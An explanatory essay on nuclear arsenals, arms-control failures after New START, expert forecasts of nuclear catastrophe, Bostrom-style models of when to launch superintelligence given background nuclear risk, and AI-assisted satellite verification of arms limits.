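# Whether Advanced AI Could Help Manage Nuclear Weapons Risk Before Arms Races Are Resolved

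## What is the nuclear danger, and what would resolve an arms race?

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. But no treaty has capped the two largest arsenals since February 2026, and all nine states are modernising their weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) has also advanced quickly. Some writers argue that sufficiently capable AI could help societies govern dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons, even while arms races remain unresolved, and that this is a reason to want such AI early. Others reply that nuclear-armed states may not be the first to get it, and that a race to build it could make nuclear war more likely.

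Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including research. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Systems in late 2026 partly meet the description of advanced AI. They write and test software, solve hard mathematical problems and complete long computer tasks with little supervision, but they still fail at much ordinary professional work. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, cited a July warning from leading technologists in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). They warned that they could be close to automating AI research. Kimball also described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

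### Deterrence and the race it feeds

Governments justify nuclear weapons mainly by nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom endorsed the idea in a joint statement in January 2022, which the Russian state news agency TASS published in full as *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*. They held that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve defence, deter aggression and prevent war.

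A threat to retaliate deters an attack only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive that attack. A state that could lose all its warheads in one surprise attack would also feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Governments therefore want a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. They hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks and bury them in hardened silos. Some also keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads can land, which gives leaders little time to check whether an alarm is false.

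An arms race can start when a step that makes one side safer takes away the other side's second strike. Suppose State A has 40 warheads and expects half of them to survive a surprise attack. It judges that 20 warheads reaching the attacker would be enough to deter one. State B, which has no plans to attack anyone, then builds a missile defence that can stop 10, so only 10 of A's warheads would get through. To get back to 20, A needs 30 survivors, which means 60 warheads in all. B's purely defensive system has left it facing 20 more warheads than before, and B will probably want more interceptors. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can occur even if neither government is aggressive, as long as each plans for the worst about the other.

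Real cases are messier, but the yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose warhead counts are the usual reference, shows the pattern. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) covers both American plans for Golden Dome, a missile-defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, and North Korean tests of highly manoeuvrable missiles meant to get past defences. SIPRI noted that American advocates of a larger deployed force present it as a reaction to China's new deployments. In *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Kimball said that if the United States adds deployed weapons, Russia will likely follow, and China will likely build faster to keep its ability to retaliate.

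It is harder to tell whether deterrence works than its defenders and critics tend to admit. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, saw the conflict as a challenge to the logic of deterrence, but one could equally argue that fear of nuclear war helped keep the fighting short.

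SIPRI (2026) estimated that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, 54 fewer than a year earlier and far below the mid-1980s peak of more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*). The total fell because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. But the number available for use rose by roughly 130, to 9,745, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 4,012 of those were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. *Global Risk* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, gives 3,912 deployed warheads instead. That is also SIPRI's figure for January 2025, so the gap may only reflect when each table was updated. All these counts are outside estimates, because governments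 keep the numbers secret.

### What would count as resolved

An arms race is resolved when rivals keep verified limits and none expects to gain by breaking them. This does not require disarmament, since the rivals may keep large arsenals and still dislike each other, but it does require more than a signed treaty or a decade of calm.

The United States and Russia came closest to it with New START, the treaty that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range weapons) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty also capped total launchers at 800 and provided for data exchanges and regular inspections, according to Spanish public broadcaster RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

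New START weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for one more year so that the two sides could negotiate a successor. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

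That history shows the three obstacles to resolving an arms race: limits nobody can check, promises nobody can rely on later, and arsenals of very different sizes.

Verifying an arms limit means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the agreement. Satellites can count silos and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile. This matters a good deal now because SIPRI expects Russia's deployed force to grow mainly through more warheads on each missile, and the American force could grow partly by adding warheads to existing launchers. Secrecy is also increasing. The United Kingdom no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would stop too.

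Without inspections, accusations tend to go unresolved. The day after New START expired, the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected the charge, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Officials from the two countries have since met quietly to discuss it. Proposals for remote monitoring, some using AI, are meant to supply evidence without sending inspectors into secret sites.

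Even perfect verification would only tell a government what its rival is doing now, not what it might do in ten years, under another leader or with a stronger economy. Disputes over other issues have also repeatedly halted nuclear talks. Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin refused American inspections, saying that Washington and its allies wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. China met the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. According to RTVE, Putin complained that the earlier treaties belonged to a climate of trust that no longer existed. Inspections are most useful to governments that distrust each other, but a government still has to trust its rival enough to let the inspectors in.

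The unequal sizes of the arsenals make a three-way agreement even harder. SIPRI estimates that the United States has 5,042 warheads, Russia 5,420 and China about 620. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks now, according to *中国回应无核化* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has argued that arms control without China no longer makes sense because its stockpile is growing so fast. Both positions are understandable, since equal percentage cuts would lock in China's inferiority, while a treaty with Russia alone would constrain the United States but not China. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then, according to SIPRI, China would have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian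 stockpile.

One suggestion is to apply New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers to all three countries. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the think-tank European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that Beijing might accept because the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed the ceiling even with every launcher loaded. For the same reason, the cap would restrain China very little. The think-tank added that such an arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Russia has wanted Britain and France included in any multilateral talks, but both have resisted, arguing much as China does that their arsenals are small.

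### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic forum. It was the first summit of its kind, and Trump had pushed to put nuclear weapons on the agenda. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The last is two sentences long and covers nuclear weapons. In it, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

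They set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they also announced no arms-control negotiations, and that Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no basis for expecting talks soon, let alone for discussing their format.

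In Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball was disappointed and observed that the United States, Russia and China had gone further in 2022, when they joined France and Britain in naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have also held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control. When Kimball wrote, the United States was not holding nuclear negotiations with Russia or China in any format. He proposes that the five governments begin by freezing the size of their nuclear forces.

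The one hint of movement was that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It would be unwise to rely much on this omission. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China had responded to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the usual condition with a specific number. After the meeting, he told Reuters that he loved the concept of a limit but that agreeing to one was very hard for him as president (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

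Smaller measures look more attainable. Russia already has agreements with both the United States and China to give notice of missile launches, and the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks a three-way agreement is feasible. That would make it less likely that a launch is mistaken for an attack, but it would not slow the arms race.

### How likely is a nuclear catastrophe?

The largest attempt to put a number on the danger is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among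 the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave a median of 10%.

These figures are easier to compare with others as yearly rates. If P is the chance over T years and the yearly chance r stays constant, then 1 − P = (1 − r)^T, so r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Participants answered between March and May 2024, a little under 21 years before 2045. The experts' 5% comes to about 0.25% a year, or one in 400, and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

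Williams and colleagues also gathered estimates from earlier surveys and converted them to annual figures. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a separate group of forecasters estimated the chance that full-scale nuclear war would occur in 2022.

| Event | Who answered, and when | Median or group estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
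| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons cut world population by at least 10% by 2030 | 12 experts, 2022 | 1% | 0.11% |
| Same event | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% | 0.056% |
| Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | Forecasters, 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Same event | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
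| Same event | 401 members of the public, 2024 | 10% | 0.5% |

Some of the spread arises because the rows describe different events, and a single attack is more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Much of the rest is disagreement. The middle half of the experts' estimates in 2024 ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or roughly 0.05% to 1% a year. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives a starker example. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

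There are also good reasons to be cautious about the medians. Most of the evidence that skilled forecasters beat chance comes from questions about events one to six months ahead, as Williams and colleagues acknowledged, and few of their experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The historical record doesn't settle the matter either. If the true risk were 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without a catastrophe. At 5% a year, the chance would have been under 2%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against the highest rates, but it barely helps distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%. The survey medians are best read as informed opinion about the rough size of the risk, not as estimates accurate to two digits.

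The rate is not constant either. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%. The median forecast of catastrophe would more than double if that invasion happened, and triple if fighting between Russia and the United States killed at least 500 people. Summits between adversaries left the median forecast unchanged, which is relevant to Shenzhen.

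The same experts thought governments could reduce the danger without first ending their rivalry. They judged that six policies together would halve the risk. They most favoured a secure crisis-communications network linking all nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own weapons might go off by accident or mistake. The median expert gave each of these two policies only a 15% chance of adoption.

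Small yearly risks also add up. *Atomic Horizons*, from the Open Nuclear Network, illustrates this with a frequent flyer who takes a hundred trips, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay. At the experts' rate of 0.25% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear catastrophe is about 12% over fifty years and 22% over a century. At the superforecasters' rate, it is about 2.5% over fifty years and 5% over a century.

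## Why might it be better for advanced AI to come early?

When a danger adds up year after year, people have a reason to want it ended soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He considered superintelligence one of those threats, but thought humanity would have to face it eventually. He wanted it to come early because it could advise governments on policy and help reduce the other risks.

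Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, particularly tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment and destroy it. If these machines come first, humanity has to survive them unaided and then survive the creation of superintelligence too, since nanotechnology does little to make that safer. If a safe superintelligence comes first, it can design defences before the machines spread. Bostrom discussed the preferred order of arrival again in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

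Suppose, using made-up numbers, that nanotechnology has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe without superintelligent help, and that superintelligence has a 10% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra time to reduce its risk from 10% to 5%, developing nanotechnology first would give 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, and developing superintelligence first would no longer be safer.

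Bostrom drew a wider policy from this, called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. In biology, he wanted vaccines and sensors sooner and biological weapons later. He preferred this to outright bans because he doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. However, he limited that doubt to technologies that do not need rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Nuclear weapons need both, so prohibition and inspection are more likely to work on them than on self-copying machines. The 2002 paper contains almost nothing else about nuclear weapons. Bostrom called reducing the risk of nuclear war a well-recognised priority and wrote that he had nothing to add to the existing literature.

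It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gave the examples of second-strike forces and missile shields, which can be seen as defensive or offensive depending on who is judging. Superintelligence is even harder to classify. Nielsen objected that it makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspected that few people in 2024 would count work on it as protective, but he was coming to think it at least plausible that humanity would need superintelligence for protection.

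### Nuclear weapons already exist

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes state risk, which accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from step risk, which arises once, in passing from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without efforts to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. People therefore have some reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. They have no such general reason to hurry through a step risk, where the best timing depends on what makes the step dangerous.

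Creating superintelligence is the usual example of a step risk. Most state risks are natural, like asteroids, but nuclear weapons are a human-made one. Humanity took the step of inventing them in the 1940s and has faced the danger of living with them every year since.

The ordering argument applies quite differently to nuclear weapons because they already exist. Superintelligence could still come before advanced nanotechnology, but at best it can shorten the period during which nuclear weapons threaten everyone. If it arrived ten years sooner and ended the nuclear danger completely, it would avoid roughly a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe at the nuclear experts' median rate of 0.25% a year, or about 0.5% at the superforecasters' rate of 0.05%. But researchers would also have ten fewer years to make superintelligence safer.

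According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of chapter 14, Bostrom judged the dangers of waiting (the state risks of the world before AI) to be low compared with the step risk of AI. This was a big reason he considered faster progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable, since it would bring machine intelligence sooner. It is consistent to want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology and still want both to arrive late.

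The same summary contains an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought the state risks might be larger than they look. There are about 10^22 detectable stars and no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not AI, because an AI that escaped control and spread through space would also be visible. Something else would have to be stopping civilisations, quite possibly before they build superintelligence. One participant replied that the known dangers, even combined, don't look nearly deadly enough to do this, which suggests that the hard step is in the past. The argument is a reason for some humility about unknown risks, but not evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

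### How long would it be worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom cites a minimal model from 2021 that formalizes the trade-off between accumulating background risk and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, humanity either survives until it launches a safe superintelligence, after which all danger is over, or goes extinct.

Let L be the yearly rate of extinction from background dangers, and let r be the probability that a superintelligence launched at time t causes extinction. Safety research reduces r at a proportional rate k, so that r = r₀ × exp(−kt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today. The chance of surviving until time t is exp(−Lt). The probability of success is therefore

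S(t) = exp(−Lt) × (1 − r).

The best launch date is the one that makes S largest. Taking the logarithm of S and differentiating with respect to t gives

−L + kr/(1 − r).

The first term is the cost of waiting a little longer and the second is the gain. Waiting helps while the gain exceeds the cost, which is true until

r = L/(k + L).

Suppose safety research cuts the risk from AI by about 10% a year, so k = 0.1. If the background risk is 0.1% a year (L = 0.001), humanity should wait to launch until the AI risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the background risk is ten times higher, at 1% a year (L = 0.01), humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to 0.01/0.11, or about 9%.

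Published estimates of nuclear risk can replace these round numbers, though most concern catastrophes well short of extinction. One exception, noted in Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.001% a year. The last column below assumes that a superintelligence launched today would have a 10% chance of causing extinction.

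| Background risk | Per year | AI risk at which to launch | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round number, high | 1% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Nuclear experts, 2024: more than 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 2.4% | 14 |
| Experts, 2022: nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 1.1% | 22 |
| Round number, low | 0.1% | 1.0% | 23 |
| Superforecasters, 2024: more than 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.5% | 30 |
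| Ord: existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 69 |

Even at the nuclear experts' rate, which treats every catastrophe as extinction, the best wait is 14 years. Launching immediately would succeed with probability 90%, compared with about 94% after 14 years and about 88% after 50 years. Waiting can therefore be worse than launching immediately, but on these figures only if the wait lasts decades. If the risk of launching today were 50% rather than 10%, every wait in the table would be 16 years longer.

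The weak point is k, the rate at which safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, because nobody has measured it. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the experts' nuclear rate would justify launching at any AI risk below 20%. A world facing a 10% risk should then launch at once, because waiting would add too little safety. At k = 0.5, six years of work would cut the risk from 10% to the new launch point of 0.5%. Someone who expects safety research to achieve little and someone who expects it to progress very fast can therefore both favour a fairly early launch, for opposite reasons.

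McAleese reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons with simpler arithmetic. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce that by about one percentage point. On Ord's figures, a year's delay adds only about 0.001 percentage points of nuclear risk, a thousandth of the AI risk it removes. McAleese stressed how uncertain his numbers were, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to reverse the comparison. He thought the best argument for hurrying was that future technologies such as synthetic biology might let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Only a few governments have nuclear weapons, and humanity has at least some practice in restraining them.

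### Do the assumptions hold for nuclear weapons?

In the model, people can launch superintelligence whenever they choose. Allowing for the possibility that an attempt might fail does not change the best time to try, as long as failure leaves everything else as it was. But a serious attempt could change the background risk, for instance by alarming a nuclear-armed rival. And until someone can build superintelligence, nuclear risk accumulates whatever governments decide about launch dates, and the only way to shorten the exposure is to speed up the research.

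A larger problem is that successfully building superintelligence would not necessarily end all background risk. A superintelligence might cure diseases without any government giving up its means of defence, but it could not remove nuclear weapons that way. The nine countries that have them would have to agree to limits, or someone would have to disarm them by force, and trying to do so could start the war that superintelligence was meant to prevent. Advanced AI that only matches skilled humans would help less, through better analysis and monitoring and perhaps better treaty proposals. Nuclear risk is therefore a reason to have advanced AI sooner only to the extent that AI would reduce it.

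The background nuclear risk also need not stay constant, because governments can lower it by means other than AI. If it never fell below some fixed level, launching even a very dangerous superintelligence would eventually be worthwhile in the model, since extinction would otherwise be certain in the end. The experts surveyed in 2024 thought that six policies together would halve the nuclear risk. Lowering it strengthens the case for slower AI development. In the model, going from 0.25% to 0.125% a year halves the acceptable AI risk, from 2.4% to 1.2%, and makes it worth waiting about seven years longer.

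Another problem is treating nuclear war as extinction. The survey's threshold for a nuclear catastrophe was 10 million deaths, a little over 0.1% of the world's population. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives all-out nuclear war as an example of a disaster that humanity could survive, although he was not certain that civilisation would recover if it collapsed. The experts' estimated rate for a nuclear catastrophe is 250 times Ord's rate for an existential one, so if both were right, roughly one in 250 nuclear catastrophes would permanently ruin humanity's future.

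Ord's number is the right one if the only goal is humanity's long-term survival. Most people would find that goal too narrow, because it gives no weight to a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover. A rough remedy is to count each nuclear catastrophe as some fraction of an extinction. If it counts as a tenth, the experts' 0.25% becomes 0.025%, the acceptable AI risk falls to about 0.25%, and the wait from a 10% starting point is 37 years. Almost any reasonable fraction makes nuclear war a weaker reason to hurry than the raw survey figures suggest.

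### A frightened government would wait less

So far L has stood for a danger to humanity as a whole, but a government could also lose everything it cares about in a war that most of the world survives, through a nuclear strike on its capital, an invasion or the collapse of the state. If it believes that superintelligence would protect it from these dangers, its own L includes them as well when it decides how long to wait for safer AI.

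Suppose a government faces a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, by its own estimate, while humanity's background risk is 0.1%. If waiting reduces the risk from launching AI by about 10% a year (k = 0.1), the government would accept a 9% chance that AI kills everyone, while humanity should wait until the chance falls to 1%. Starting from a 10% risk, the government would launch after about one year and humanity after 23. Even a careful and well-informed government could make this choice, because it counts all of its own gain from launching, while most of the possible loss falls on people in other countries who don't face the same threat. States under serious military threat have the strongest motive to launch early, which is worrying because several of them have nuclear weapons.

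This has led to a worry that sharing safety techniques could increase the danger by prompting the government to launch superintelligence too early. Sharing a technique would increase the danger only if something else, such as a treaty or a shortage of computer chips, would otherwise have delayed the launch for much longer. Suppose the risk is currently 12%, the government would launch at 9%, and humanity would do better to wait for 1%. If researchers publish a technique that halves the risk to 6%, the government launches now. Without that technique, at the same pace of progress, the risk would have fallen to 9% within three years, and the government would have launched then, at a higher risk than 6%.

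### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside humanity's long-term survival and asked what would be best for people who already exist. He compared AI development to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejected the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient, but going without it is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

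The simplest version of his argument assumes people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit on x would be 33%.

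The choice is less stark when waiting can make AI safer. Bostrom's timing model has the same structure as the earlier one, but uses an individual's chance of dying, about 2.5% a year, instead of the risk of human extinction. If safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when that risk has fallen to about 19%. At that pace, the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of eight months if the risk is 20% today and a little over nine years if it is 50%. Without safety progress, launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95% risk. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the waits generally grow, and never launching becomes best in some cases where launching immediately had been.

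A more detailed version lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after a sufficiently capable system is built, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by pushing development into secret programmes or provoking conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating.

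Nuclear weapons contribute very little to these results. Ordinary mortality is 170,000 deaths a day, so it takes about two months to reach 10 million, the survey's threshold for a nuclear catastrophe. Even if every nuclear catastrophe killed half of humanity, the experts' rate of 0.25% a year would add only about 0.125 percentage points to a person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying. Bostrom mentions that superintelligence could help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and that slightly less capable systems might help trigger one, but his conclusion rests almost entirely on medicine.

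The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), found Bostrom's paper shocking because Bostrom had done so much to make human extinction a serious subject. He mainly objected that it leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also objected that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences. He suggested that ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Above all, Häggström wanted consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a gamble. He feared what would happen if policymakers took the calculations literally.

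Bostrom had acknowledged some of this. In a note at the top of the forum version, he explains that he originally meant to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done". In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he would not argue that caring only about existing people was the correct stance. He saw it as one component of a more plausible view, and pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. Another reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that many people alive today want humanity to continue.

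Häggström is right that the result depends heavily on whose interests count. With the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when AI risk is about 19% in the model that counts only the lifespans of existing people, and about 1% in the model that counts humanity's survival and assumes background dangers of 0.1% a year. He is less fair in treating the result as a policy recommendation, since Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Yet Bostrom's paper presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that it applies only on one moral view. The analogy also fails because a heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas most of the people whose lives depend on a superintelligence would have no say in whether a company or government launched it.

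## Could AI check whether states keep nuclear limits?

AI well short of superintelligence could help governments check whether their rivals are keeping to an agreed nuclear limit. Part of that job needs only existing image-recognition software. Another part would need an AI system that two hostile governments both trusted with military secrets, and nobody has built one.

### What there is to count

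A nuclear limit can cover launchers (missile silos, mobile launch vehicles, submarine tubes and bombers), the warheads loaded on them, warheads in storage, or fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used to make warheads).

Launchers are the easiest to check because they are large, and they also mattered most to Cold War treaty negotiators. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) explains that these negotiators mainly wanted to rule out a surprise first strike, and a warhead stored in a bunker cannot be used in one. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 had no inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence, known to diplomats as national technical means, and promised not to obstruct the other's. On-site inspections came later, with the treaty that eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In 1991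 the two governments signed a 74-page inspection protocol.

Deployed warheads are harder to count because satellite cameras cannot see inside a missile. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile and the host country exposed its front section. Each re-entry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere, stayed under a cover. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the number the host had declared. If the host said an object was not nuclear, they could test it with a radiation detector. Each country could make up to ten visits a year to operating bases and eight to other sites.

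The 1991 START treaty and New START had some of the strictest verification systems governments have ever accepted. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification systems of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. START got 58.7 and New START 56.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, got 18.8. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences between scores mean little. They attribute the two treaties' high scores to the equal standing of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, which let each side demand as much access as it gave. China is in a different position because its arsenal is much smaller.

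New START's inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes how treaties that check only delivery systems leave large stockpiles of surplus warheads unexamined. To count those, an inspector has to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning how it works. Physicists have developed two kinds of test, both based on the radiation that uranium and plutonium give off. An attribute test checks whether the readings fall within agreed ranges. A template test compares them with readings from a reference warhead. Inspectors could pick this warhead from a deployed missile on a surprise visit, since a state that depends on deterrence is unlikely to deploy fakes. In both tests, an "information barrier" hides the raw readings and shows only the result. According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has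 yet used any of these systems.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has a large inspectorate for fissile material. It uses declarations, samples, seals and cameras to check civilian nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons. In 1991 the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much the agency could miss by inspecting only what governments declared, and in 1997 its board approved a new agreement giving inspectors wider access. But the military plants that produce warhead material in nuclear-armed states remain largely outside this system.

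### Inspection by satellite

Three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda (2025) proposed a substitute for its inspections in *Inspections without Inspectors*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. Russia no longer wanted American inspectors on its bases, so under their scheme the inspected state would arrange its weapons so that the other side's satellites could see them, without any visits.

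The two governments would begin by reaffirming New START's limits and again exchanging data on the number, type and location of their launchers and deployed warheads. They would also notify each other when they produced or eliminated one. Analysts can learn much more from a satellite image when they have a declaration to check it against.

Counting silos is fairly easy. Digging a single American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and states tend to build silos in large groups far from cities. In 2021 analysts outside government found hundreds of new ones in northern China. One of them wrote for Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation, that inflatable domes had revealed the silos. The domes kept out the desert weather and blocked the view from above, but they were so distinctive that researchers used them to find three more fields, with room for 320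 silos.

To check whether a silo holds a missile, the inspecting side would name the silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed over. The best ordinary commercial images show details about 30 centimetres across, which may not be enough. Morić and Korda examined one such image of a submarine with its hatches open and could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or protective water seals. A classified photograph that Donald Trump posted online in 2019 revealed that American government satellites could resolve details of 10 centimetres or less. The host could also help by painting missile covers in bright colours or putting radar reflectors in empty silos.

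Bombers and mobile launchers would carry codes large enough to read from space. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch an air base continually, and an AI algorithm would find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read the codes. Crews could cover the codes on mobile launchers before going on patrol, so the codes would not help anyone track them.

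The simplest way to count warheads is a rule that assigns every missile of a given type a fixed number, much as New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Such a rule would not count any warheads added to existing missiles, which is how SIPRI expects Russia's arsenal to grow. The alternative is for the host country to remove the cover from the front of a chosen missile and leave the re-entry vehicles in view while a satellite passes.

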